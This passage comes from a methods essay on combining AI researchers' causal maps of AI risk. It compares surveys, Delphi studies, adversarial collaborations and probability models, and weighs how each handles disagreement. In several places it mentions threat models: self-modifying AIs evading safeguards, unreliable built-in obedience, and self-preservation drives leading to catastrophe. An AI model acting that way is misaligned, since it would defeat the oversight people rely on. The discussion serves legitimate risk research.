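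**Meaning of a concept.** Researchers can mean different things by "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and surveys handle this differently. Field defined it as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) deliberately left it undefined and found that 51% thought AGI was inevitable and 24% did not. Respondents may have differed in their expectations about the future, in what they meant by AGI, or both. A pooled map with an "AGI" concept would have the same ambiguity unless the analyst defined the term first.

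A causal map represents what would follow if AI became more capable, not whether it will, so it loses disagreements about forecasts. Suppose two people both hold Researcher 1's map, but one expects Capability to rise by 0.1 over the next ten years and the other expects it to rise by 1. With the clipped-linear function, Risk settles at about 0.10 for the first person and 0.96 for the second. An interviewer can record this difference separately by asking each researcher how far they expect Capability to rise by a given date, then running each map with its author's own figure.

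**Values.** Two researchers may agree that regulation slows AI progress and lowers the risk of catastrophe, yet disagree about whether to regulate because one puts more weight on the cures that regulation would delay. Adding a concept for medical progress to the map would show that regulation delays it, but not how much delay either researcher would accept.

People's values also can't be inferred from their causal beliefs. In Field's survey, 57% agreed that some AIs, now or in the future, may have a welfare of their own that people should care about, and 21% disagreed. These answers correlated little with any other belief in the survey. Mental Modeler, a widely used program for drawing fuzzy cognitive maps, lets users assign a "preferred state" as a separate step. Values belong in that step, but a preference for less risk and more medical progress doesn't show which of the two someone would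 choose if they had to.

### What AI experts disagree about

A pooled map's loss of forecasts and values would matter little if experts mostly disagreed about causes. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It analyses almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. In each episode, a researcher, company leader or other guest talks for two or three hours.

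Language models summarised each guest's views on AI and extracted 1,943 conclusions about its risks and effects, together with the premises behind them. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their answers and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. Facts made up 40.9% of premises and causal claims 28.4%.

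Koçak and colleagues looked for disagreements about existential risk by pairing every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 82% of these pairs as contradictory. The next step was to find the premises that clashed and separate *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root disagreement.

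| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected if speakers disagreed equally often about every type |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value judgement | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definition | about 4% | about 6% |

Causal claims are the largest group, and speakers disagree about them more often than their share of the premises would suggest. This supports causal mapping as a way to study the debate, as does an adversarial collaboration between people with opposing views on AI risk. But about 60% of the root disagreements are not causal, and even a map that preserved every causal disagreement would leave those out.

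One of the disagreements between two of the podcast's guests, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, is almost exactly the one between Researchers 3 and 1. LeCun thinks making AI better also makes it more controllable, much as better turbojets are safer. Yampolskiy thinks AIs that can modify themselves could evade any guarantee about their behaviour. On a map, they would disagree about the sign of the arrow from Capability to Safeguards.

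In the models' analysis, however, this disagreement follows from a root disagreement about the pace of AI progress. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually enough for engineers to add safeguards along the way, and Yampolskiy does not. Three of their other disagreements follow from the same root, including one about whether developers can reliably build obedience into AI. The two remaining roots are whether well-behaved AIs could contain rogue ones and whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies is any guide to a disaster that allows no second chance. A causal map could include the question about rogue AIs, and it would show the disagreement about controllability but not the forecasts that explain it. A reader might then conclude that the two men need to study safeguards, when studying the pace of AI progress would help more.

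The method has weaknesses as a guide to what AI safety researchers think. The speakers are podcast guests, not a sample of any profession. The arguments for 76% of the conclusions depended on at least one unstated premise, which the models filled in on the assumption that the speaker was coherent. Nearly a third of causal premises and over 40% of value judgements were unstated. An interviewer drawing a causal map could ask the speaker about these.

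Two doctoral students checked the models' extraction by extracting arguments from 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewing what the models had found. In the latest version, both fully accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning. In an earlier version, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109. But the students compared the arguments with summaries that language models had written, not with the full conversations, and this check didn't cover the later step of classifying disagreements. The 40.1% is therefore less certain than the high acceptance rate might suggest.

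Disagreements about definitions may also be undercounted. The models recorded a disagreement only when two speakers made incompatible claims about the same proposition. If two speakers use "control" in different senses, the models could record no disagreement or wrongly record a causal one.

A causal map would probably capture disagreements less faithfully on some other questions about AI. In the podcast's debate about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. In its debate about AI companions, speakers often disagreed about what counts as a good relationship, and causal arrows can't represent that kind of disagreement.

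### Who is on the panel

When researchers disagree about a sign, the pooled map depends on who is on the panel. In the table, each panel has three equally weighted members, and the analyst holds Capability at 1.

| Panel | Capability → Safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Two people with Researcher 1's map and one with Researcher 3's | −0.2 | 0.54 |
| Researchers 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One person with Researcher 1's map and two with Researcher 3's | +0.2 | 0.04 |

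Between the top and bottom rows of the table, replacing one of the three participants reverses the sign of the arrow and removes nearly all of the increase in Risk, even though nobody changes their mind. The standard deviation of the arrow's weights is 0.57 on both panels, so publishing it would at least warn readers that the sign depends on a split among participants.

An analyst can also calculate how much the result depends on the mix of maps in the panel. If everyone on a larger panel held either Researcher 1's map or Researcher 3's, pooled Risk would be positive whenever more than about 31% held Researcher 1's. A reader who doubts that the panel represents the field could compare this threshold with their own guess of how many researchers in the field hold Researcher 1's map.

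The same thing happens with real answers. Field asked experts how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. The mean was 3.13, just on the agreeing side of neutral. But academics made up two-thirds of the respondents and safety researchers only 9.3%. The means for the three main professional groups were 1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Counting the groups equally gives 2.80, just on the disagreeing side. (With about ten safety researchers at most, the 1.57 is itself uncertain.)

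The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues shows that a broader sample can give quite different results. The team, based at University College London, emailed 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

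O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure as a corrective to the emphasis on long-term risks. It does show that a panel of ordinary AI researchers would draw very different maps from a panel recruited through an AI safety fellowship. If only 4 of 100 ordinary researchers drew an arrow from self-preservation drives to catastrophe, averaging all 100 maps would almost erase it, but the same arrow might be one of the strongest in a map pooled from safety researchers.

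But the 3.4% doesn't measure how many researchers believe AI could cause a catastrophe, because someone can take that possibility seriously and still worry more about misinformation. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two results are compatible because the surveys asked different people different questions.

The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because they counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The four categories add up to 10.4%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one. Karanam, who did most of the coding, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Karanam adds that few of those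 who worried about misuse said what kind. Some may have been thinking of engineered pandemics, which would count as a catastrophe on most definitions.

Another result suggests that much of this comes from whether researchers expect AGI. Among those who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The second group was also five times as likely to worry most about hype. If a study recruited a panel without asking about AGI, its pooled map could differ from another study's mainly because of a belief that neither map contains. The survey is more than two years old, and AI has advanced a lot since then, so the proportions may have changed.

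The right panel depends on the study's purpose. A study of what AI safety researchers believe should recruit AI safety researchers, and shouldn't describe the result as the view of AI experts in general. Whatever the panel, the analyst should report who took part and recalculate the pooled map with the groups in different proportions. Relevance weights would also change the proportions, but would still produce a single number for each arrow.

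### Publishing the spread of every weight

The simplest way to keep disagreements visible is to print, next to each arrow, the mean weight, the standard deviation and the number of researchers who gave the arrow a positive weight, a negative weight or none. For the arrow from Capability to Safeguards, this would be "mean 0, standard deviation 0.49, one positive, one negative, one none". The counts are probably more useful to most readers than the standard deviation, because they distinguish a disagreement about sign from one about strength.

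The map can also include the spread by attaching an uncertainty to every link, as in the fuzzy grey cognitive maps that Lavin and Giabbanelli (2017) worked with.

However, the spread of each arrow doesn't show which beliefs go together. Consider these two pairs of researchers:

| | Capability → Safeguards | Safeguards → Risk | Effect on Risk along this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.36 |
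| | +0.6 | −0.9 | −0.54 |
| Pair B | −0.6 | −0.9 | +0.54 |
| | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.36 |

Pair A has the same weights as Researchers 1 and 3. In pair B, the two people have swapped views on how much safeguards matter. Both pairs have the same mean and spread on each arrow, so they would look identical in a published table. But on average, capability lowers risk through this path by 0.09 in pair A and raises it by 0.09 in pair B.

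Treating each arrow's range as independent also produces combinations of weights that none of the researchers believes. If the analyst uses the most pessimistic of the three researchers' weights for every arrow, Risk reaches its limit of 1. But that result requires combining Researcher 1's view that capability weakens safeguards with Researcher 3's view that safeguards are crucial.

The analyst could also publish the correlations between arrows, but a map with 28 arrows has 378 pairs, and a panel of a few dozen people is too small to estimate that many correlations reliably. If participants consent, publishing their individual matrices without names would preserve everything, but in a small field, colleagues might recognise who drew an unusual map.

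### Pooling within camps

To avoid averaging people who disagree, the analyst could average only people who broadly agree and publish one map per camp. Koçak and colleagues do something similar with arguments from podcasts. They listed the causal mechanisms that optimists and pessimists rely on separately, 70 in all for existential risk, then matched the two lists to a set of common questions. The pessimists' most common mechanism is a superintelligent AI pursuing goals that have no place for humans. The optimists' most common one is that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence, which is a forecast rather than a causal mechanism.

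A separate map for each camp lets a reader compare the camps directly, and the sign disagreement doesn't cancel out as long as the two sides are in different camps. But someone has to define the camps, and the definition can change the findings. In the example, Researcher 2 could fit in a camp with either of the other two.

| How the analyst divides the researchers | Risk for one camp | Risk for the other |
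|---|---|---|
| By whether capable AI raises risk | 0.69 (Researchers 1 and 2) | −0.54 (Researcher 3) |
| By whether something in the map counteracts the danger | 0.96 (Researcher 1) | 0.17 (Researchers 2 and 3) |

The first division puts Researchers 1 and 2 together because both drew an arrow from Capability to Risk. The second puts Researchers 2 and 3 together because one expects governments to respond to the danger and the other expects safeguards to improve. Both divisions are reasonable, but the camps in the first disagree about whether more capable AI is dangerous. The camps in the second appear to agree that it is and disagree only about how dangerous, because Researcher 2's views outweigh Researcher 3's in their joint map.

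A computer can group the maps by similarity, but someone still has to decide how to group them. Schuerkamp and colleagues note that fuzzy c-means, one method for clustering fuzzy cognitive maps, requires the modeller to set the number of clusters. They also say that no existing method of combining maps reconciles people's viewpoints automatically.

Field's two world views are clusters of beliefs, not of people. The network includes correlations as weak as 0.25, so many respondents must hold some beliefs from each cluster. In the survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These statements are on opposite sides, yet at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both (43 + 77 − 100). An analyst who sorted everyone into "tool" and "agent" camps would have to assign these people to one camp even though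 they hold beliefs from both.

People within a camp may also reach the same conclusion for different reasons. There were 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, but the pessimists' most common mechanism appeared in only 14 chains of reasoning, from 12 speakers. Averaging within a camp can still shrink the weights of arrows that few of its members drew, so the follow-up questions remain necessary.

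The analyst should therefore assign participants to camps based on their answers to a few questions asked before anyone draws a map, such as whether more capable AI makes control easier or harder. The analyst should also let participants belong to no camp, and publish the results for at least one other way of grouping them.

### Running every map

The analyst can avoid defining camps by running each researcher's map separately and showing the distribution of answers. In the example, the three answers for Risk were −0.54, 0.60 and 0.96. Both their mean and the pooled result fall in the wide gap between the first two answers. A chart of a hundred such answers would show whether the field has one cluster of opinion or several.

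*Special Fuzzy Matrices for Social Scientists* (2007) builds a similar idea into the model. It keeps the experts' matrices side by side as one system instead of adding them together, so contradictory opinions do not cancel out. This passes the test of faithfulness for causal beliefs almost by definition, because it discards nothing, but a reader would still have to make sense of a hundred matrices.

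A study by Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman gives some evidence that the results calculated from individual maps reflect people's views. They collected causal maps from 94 employees about the consequences of a merger and used each map to calculate the merger's total effect on that employee's goals. This total correlated strongly with the employee's attitude to the merger. A study of AI researchers could make the same check by asking each researcher whether more capable AI would make the world more dangerous and comparing the answer with the result from their map.

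The distribution shows how far apart people are, but not why. Two researchers whose maps both give 0.64 may be thinking of entirely different catastrophes. Septer and colleagues also propose a method for finding the links that contribute most to differences in attitude. A simple version for the example is to take Researcher 3's map and replace one weight at a time with Researcher 1's:

| Change to Researcher 3's map | Risk |
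|---|---|
| None | −0.54 |
| Capability → Safeguards becomes −0.6 instead of +0.6 | +0.54 |
| Capability → Risk becomes +0.6 instead of zero | +0.06 |
| Safeguards → Risk becomes −0.6 instead of −0.9 | −0.36 |

The two researchers should first discuss the arrow from Capability to Safeguards, which matters most but disappeared from the pooled map. Septer and colleagues designed their measures for maps without loops. In a map with strong loops, the effect of one weight depends more on all the others, so the analyst would have to make the replacements in both directions and compare the results.

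Running the maps separately also can't reveal a loop whose links come from several people's maps, and finding such loops is one of the main reasons to pool them. The distribution of answers still depends on who took part. A different panel wouldn't change any individual's answer, but it would change how many people appear at each point on the chart, and readers are likely to mistake the biggest cluster for the view of the field.

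### The case for a single map

A group will find it hard to discuss a hundred maps, or even three camp maps. A single map gives everyone the same thing to correct. In an example from *models as interested amateurs*, by the British policy evaluation research centre CECAN, local people with different interests in a river in the north of England built one fuzzy cognitive map together as they considered the future of a large, ageing barrage.

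CECAN says the most valuable part was perhaps that people discovered for themselves what they didn't know and which of their assumptions might be wrong. To draw the map, they had to agree on the links between the main factors. CECAN also found that participants in its modelling projects were willing to criticise a model because doing so wouldn't hurt anyone's feelings, and that this led them to discuss sensitive subjects they might otherwise have avoided.

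This would be useful in AI safety, where some disagreements have become personal. Nobody has to defend a combined map, so the complaint that it belongs to no one may even describe an advantage here.

The people at the river built their map through discussion, though, which can hide disagreement as effectively as averaging can. Vasslides and Jensen (2015) cite earlier findings that groups tend to converge on the majority's view.

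A single map can avoid this if the group isn't required to agree on every arrow. Where the signs conflict, the map could have two arrows between the same concepts, one positive and one negative, each labeled with its number of supporters and a short reason. The analyst would run the map once with each arrow. In the example, with the other pooled weights unchanged, a Capability-to-Safeguards weight of −0.6 puts Risk at 0.70, and a weight of +0.6 puts it at 0.10. The group would then have one map to work on, and readers could see that most of the expected increase in risk depends on an arrow whose sign the researchers dispute.

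## Other ways of pooling causal models of AI risk

Nobody has published a fuzzy cognitive map drawn by AI safety researchers, so nobody can directly test one against the alternatives. Since 2021, several projects have collected experts' beliefs about AI risk by other methods. Some produce diagrams without numbers, and others estimate the probability of a defined event. Most cannot represent feedback loops.

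### Diagrams without numbers

Surveys of forecasts show how much experts disagree about AI progress, but not why they disagree or what would change their minds. Cremer and Whittlestone (2024), in *Artificial Canaries*, give this as a reason to map causes. Like Gruetzemacher and Paradice, they want to show how milestones depend on each other. Their method, which they first published in 2021, looks for early warning signs ("canaries") of a major change, such as AI that undermines democracy or AI that does every job better than people. It has three steps:

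1. Experts list milestones on the way to the change.
2. Experts draw arrows between the milestones to show which ones make others possible.
3. The analyst picks out the milestones that underpin many others. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking machine learning researchers about the limitations of the methods they use every day, then turning those limitations into milestones towards human-level AI. They advise against asking for the milestones directly, because that question lies outside the researchers' expertise. The same advice would improve interviews for a fuzzy map. An engineer knows from experience how a competitor's release affects testing at their own company, but not how racing affects the chance of a catastrophe.

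The experts debate and draw the graph together, and a survey of a wider group can then show which milestones most people accept. This could remove a milestone that only a few specialists consider important. The method doesn't rule out loops, but they would rarely make sense, since nobody needs to reach the same milestone twice.

Numbers on the arrows are optional in Cremer and Whittlestone's method. They warn that for very broad questions numbers "might communicate a false sense of certainty", while in narrower areas with more evidence numbers may help show which links are stronger. By that standard, numbers are easier to justify on some arrows of a fuzzy map than on others. Researchers could check a weight from Racing to Capability against the history of AI releases, but they have nothing similar for the arrow from Capability to Risk. Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype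 and illustrate it with two examples, so it doesn't yet have a track record.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, also from 2021, started from a diagram of hypotheses that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew in 2019. The team expanded it using published arguments, their own judgment and comments from other researchers. The expanded diagram covers questions such as how fast computer hardware will improve, whether AI will advance suddenly, and whether developers could correct a misaligned AI after building it. In a second stage, which was still mostly a plan in 2021, experts would supply probabilities, which users could replace with their own. A simulation would then estimate the chance of each type of catastrophe, using either selected experts' probabilities or a weighted average.

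An arrow from one hypothesis to another in the project's diagram means that learning about the first should change the estimate for the second, even if the first doesn't cause the second. For instance, analogies with human evolution inform estimates of how suddenly AI will advance, although evolution doesn't make AI advance. The diagram can therefore include evidence and arguments, which don't belong on a fuzzy map. However, it can't contain loops, such as a danger that prompts governments to act and is then reduced by their actions.

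The diagram shows disputed hypotheses separately, so two people who disagree about one can use the same structure and enter different probabilities. This only works if the team has included that hypothesis, and the team asked readers to report any missing ones.

Commenting on a draft also takes participants less time than drawing a map from scratch. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), two groups of people with an interest in a particular algorithm annotated a draft map of it, each in a three-hour workshop. But participants may correct details of the draft without questioning its overall structure.

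*Solving the Right Problem*, a more recent systematic review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, covers documents that describe threat models, which are accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The team searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and asked experts for anything it had missed. The review is the first stage of a larger project to identify gaps and disagreements and work towards a consensus among researchers. In May 2026 the team had not yet reviewed all the candidate documents, and searches found no later results.

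The finished catalogue could supply the shared list of concepts that a fuzzy map needs. But it would need additions, because the review excludes documents that take the threat for granted and discuss only how to reduce the risk. Without them, the list might have many concepts that increase danger and few that reduce it, which would make balancing loops harder to draw.

### Everyone's own probabilities on one tree

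Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues put numbers on a shared diagram in *We made a map of the doom debate*, which they published in May 2026 through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. Their website shows possible futures as a tree that splits in two at each of these questions:

- Does AI make the danger worse?
- If so, does most of the danger come from a single AI or from several?
- Does the single AI have an internal model of the harm it is causing?
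- If it does, does it expect that harm?

Users set their own probabilities for each branch, and the website calculates the total chance of an existential catastrophe within, say, 30 years. Herrington and colleagues wanted a structure that everyone could accept whatever their views, so they used splits that are true by logic, such as "either AI makes the danger worse or it doesn't."

The website compares two people's trees rather than averaging their answers. It calculates how far one person's total would move if they adopted the other's number for a single branch. In one example, person A raises the chance of catastrophe in a world with several AIs from 10% to 15%, and A's total rises by 2.2 percentage points. This implies that A gives that kind of world a probability of about 44% (2.2 / 5). Swapping one weight at a time between Researchers 1 and 3 served the same purpose of finding the disagreement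 that matters most.

Agreeing on one branch can also move two people's overall risk estimates further apart. If A is more pessimistic than B overall but more optimistic about one branch, adopting B's estimate for that branch makes A even more pessimistic overall.

Readers liked the exercise but objected to the structure. Two thought the questions about what the AI knows or expects were irrelevant to the risk. Readers also wanted questions about how suddenly AI will advance, whether today's alignment techniques will keep working, and whether governments will take the danger seriously or agree on a treaty. Another reader thought misaligned superintelligence and specialised AI systems were separate risks that belonged in separate trees. A team member replied that parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

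The complaints follow from the tree's design. Everyone can accept the tree because it includes almost no causal claims, but many of the missing questions are about causes. It has no branch for racing or regulation, and a tree cannot contain loops. Fuzzy maps let people draw the concepts they care about, but the analyst then has to decide which concepts from different maps match. The tree avoids this problem because everyone uses the same branches, though people may still interpret a branch differently.

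### Estimating each step of a scenario

A probability model can include more detail if it covers a narrower event. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developed their approach at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, and have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. They choose a specific scenario, break it into steps, and estimate the risk without AI. They then choose benchmarks that measure relevant AI abilities, ask experts how much AI with those abilities would help the attacker, and combine the answers. For a cyberattack, the annual harm is roughly

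attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 10 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success causes $20 million of damage, so the average damage is $20 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the average would rise to $80 million a year.

Experts supply the estimates through the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). They first answer alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them privately, and the analyst combines the revised answers. For each quantity, at each of about five levels of AI ability, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain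 kind of malware if a particular benchmark task were the hardest that its AI could solve.

One risk model can take up to a month of part-time effort from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts gave much lower estimates than the human experts of how much an AI that had mastered one hacking benchmark would help attackers. Because one model played all five roles, their estimates are likely to share the same errors and shouldn't count as five independent opinions.

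The step that combines the answers addresses the problem that made pooled Risk differ from the mean of the three researchers' own results. Suppose an attack has two stages. Expert A gives the first stage an 80% chance of success and the second 10%, and expert B gives them 20% and 50%. Their overall estimates are 8% and 10%, which average 9%. Averaging each stage separately gives 50% and 30%, which multiply to 15%, higher than either expert's overall estimate.

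Murray and colleagues avoid this by running many simulations and taking all the numbers in each one from a single randomly chosen expert. The results are a mixture of the experts' beliefs, and disagreement between experts widens the range of results. Running each researcher's fuzzy map separately has the same advantage.

Splitting a scenario into smaller steps doesn't always help. Murray and colleagues point out that experts may imagine different mechanisms when they estimate narrow parts of it, so the combined result may not describe any coherent event. The same problem arises when a pooled map joins Researcher 3's arrow about actual risk to Researcher 2's arrow about perceived risk.

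Murray and colleagues combine the steps in a Bayesian network, which can't contain loops. For simplicity, their model also leaves out the effect of an attack's chance of success on the number of attackers, although they acknowledge that more people might attempt an attack that is more likely to work. A fuzzy map would need only one extra arrow to include this effect. The omission matters less over the single year the model covers than it would over a decade, when attackers, defenders and governments would have time to respond to each other. Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well, but make no such claim for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects.

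There is still little evidence that the estimates are accurate. In one check, the team gave an expert reviewer twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which shows that a careful reader can catch planted errors but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

### Rating and debating in rounds

A *Delphi study* collects experts' answers anonymously over several rounds and shows them each other's reasons between rounds. Noetel and colleagues used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, and 79% of them completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" included more than a million deaths or more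 than $100 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than an existential catastrophe.

The team averaged these distributions. If organisations take no further measures against AI risks, the experts' mean estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm exceeds 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate is 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities, and it falls to 12% if governments and companies take cost-effective precautions.

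The experts rated risks without drawing links between them, which makes some of the figures hard to interpret. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm, and weapons and cyberattacks a 21.0% chance. But the study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the harm would often come through another risk on the list, and an expert could have had the same catastrophe in mind for both ratings. The researchers therefore warned against combining the percentages into one overall figure, according to MIT Sloan. A causal map would show racing as a cause of several other risks instead of listing it alongside them.

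The experts' written reasons do contain loops. One expert argued that power tends to concentrate because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to benefit from it, which gives them still more power. The rating scales gave experts no way to record this reinforcing loop.

The study handles disagreement more carefully. Experts also rated each group's vulnerability to each risk and its responsibility for addressing it. The team reported consensus only if more than 60% of the experts chose the median rating and at least 90% were within one point of it. Experts mostly agreed about which groups are extremely vulnerable, but seldom about which are moderately vulnerable. Noetel and colleagues add that better evidence could settle many disputes about vulnerability, but that those about responsibility are largely about values.

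Gipiškis and colleagues list the Delphi technique and causal mapping separately, but researchers could combine them to pool fuzzy maps. In each round, they would show participants the spread of weights on each arrow and the reasons for them, then let participants revise their own maps.

Noetel and colleagues suggest that *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents study a question together, might resolve disagreements that remain after a Delphi study. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the 11 concerned participants were all domain experts. Over eight weeks, they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and updated their forecasts. The median sceptic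 spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median forecast at the start | Median forecast at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the danger after GPT-4's release.

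Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change their forecasts. For each crux, they estimated the probability of an event and what their forecast would be if it did or didn't happen. Someone whose forecast is 25% might, for example, give an event a 20% chance and expect to move to 6.2% if it happens and 29.7% if it doesn't. To be consistent, the probability-weighted average of the two new forecasts must equal the current one (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25).

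The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether an organisation that tests AI systems would find advanced autonomous abilities before 2030. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their views didn't converge. Much of the gap came from different long-term expectations, such as how soon AI will far surpass people, how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, and how well society will respond. A fuzzy map could show views about society's response as arrows like those in Researcher 2's balancing loop. The institute also found deeper differences. Sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in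 which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction.

The groups were closer when the institute asked a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. The medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The wording of the question therefore affects how divided a panel appears.

The experiment involved 22 people chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most AI researchers would react to a similar debate. It does suggest that mapping a disagreement clearly won't necessarily reduce it. Reporting the two groups separately was the right choice, because an average of about 10% would have described neither group.

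### Matching the method to the question

Fuzzy cognitive maps are best suited to questions about how social and institutional factors affect each other. Researchers might ask whether regulation slows an AI race or drives it elsewhere, and whether growing danger leads to rules that contain it. The answers depend on feedback loops, which fuzzy maps can represent and the probability models above leave out. However, nobody has shown that fuzzy maps give better answers about AI than a well-run discussion.

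A probability model is better for estimating the chance of a defined event within a fixed period, such as an AI-assisted cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion of damage next year. Regulators can compare that estimate with a limit. Murray and colleagues note, for example, that US aviation rules require the most serious aircraft failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Regulators couldn't compare a Risk value of 0.40 with such a limit.

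Some projects will need both fuzzy maps and forecasts. After researchers find an important loop in a fuzzy map, forecasters can estimate the chance of one trip around it. Suppose they give a 50% chance that a serious AI incident leads to binding rules within two years, and a 60% chance that companies release new models less often after both the incident and the rules. The chance of both steps, given the incident, is 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute has already collected conditional forecasts of this kind by asking its 2026 panel to estimate the risk of catastrophe under different speeds of AI progress.

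Forecasts would also capture some disagreements that a causal map misses, such as disagreement about the pace of AI progress, which Koçak and colleagues found in podcast arguments.

| Method | What experts supply | How answers are combined | Loops | What happens to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy cognitive map | Concepts, arrows and weights | Average weight for each arrow | Yes | Opposite signs can cancel unless the analyst reports them |
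| *Artificial Canaries* | Milestones and arrows | One graph drawn by the group | Possible, but rarely meaningful | The group debates it, and minority ideas may disappear |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risk | Comments on a diagram, with probabilities planned | Simulation using selected or averaged experts (planned) | No | Disputed hypotheses have their own places in the diagram |
| Review of threat models | Documents | Catalogue compiled by reviewers | Depends on the document | The team plans to list it, then work towards consensus |
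| AI Safety Camp tree | A probability for each branch | No averaging | No | Users see which branches separate two people |
| Quantitative risk modelling | A best guess and a range for each step | Simulation using one expert at a time | No | It widens the range of results |
| Delphi study | Ratings and reasons over three rounds | Means and medians | No causal links | Experts see it and can revise, and the rest remains as spread |
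| Adversarial collaboration | Forecasts, arguments and cruxes | A median for each side | No causal diagram | The two sides keep separate figures |
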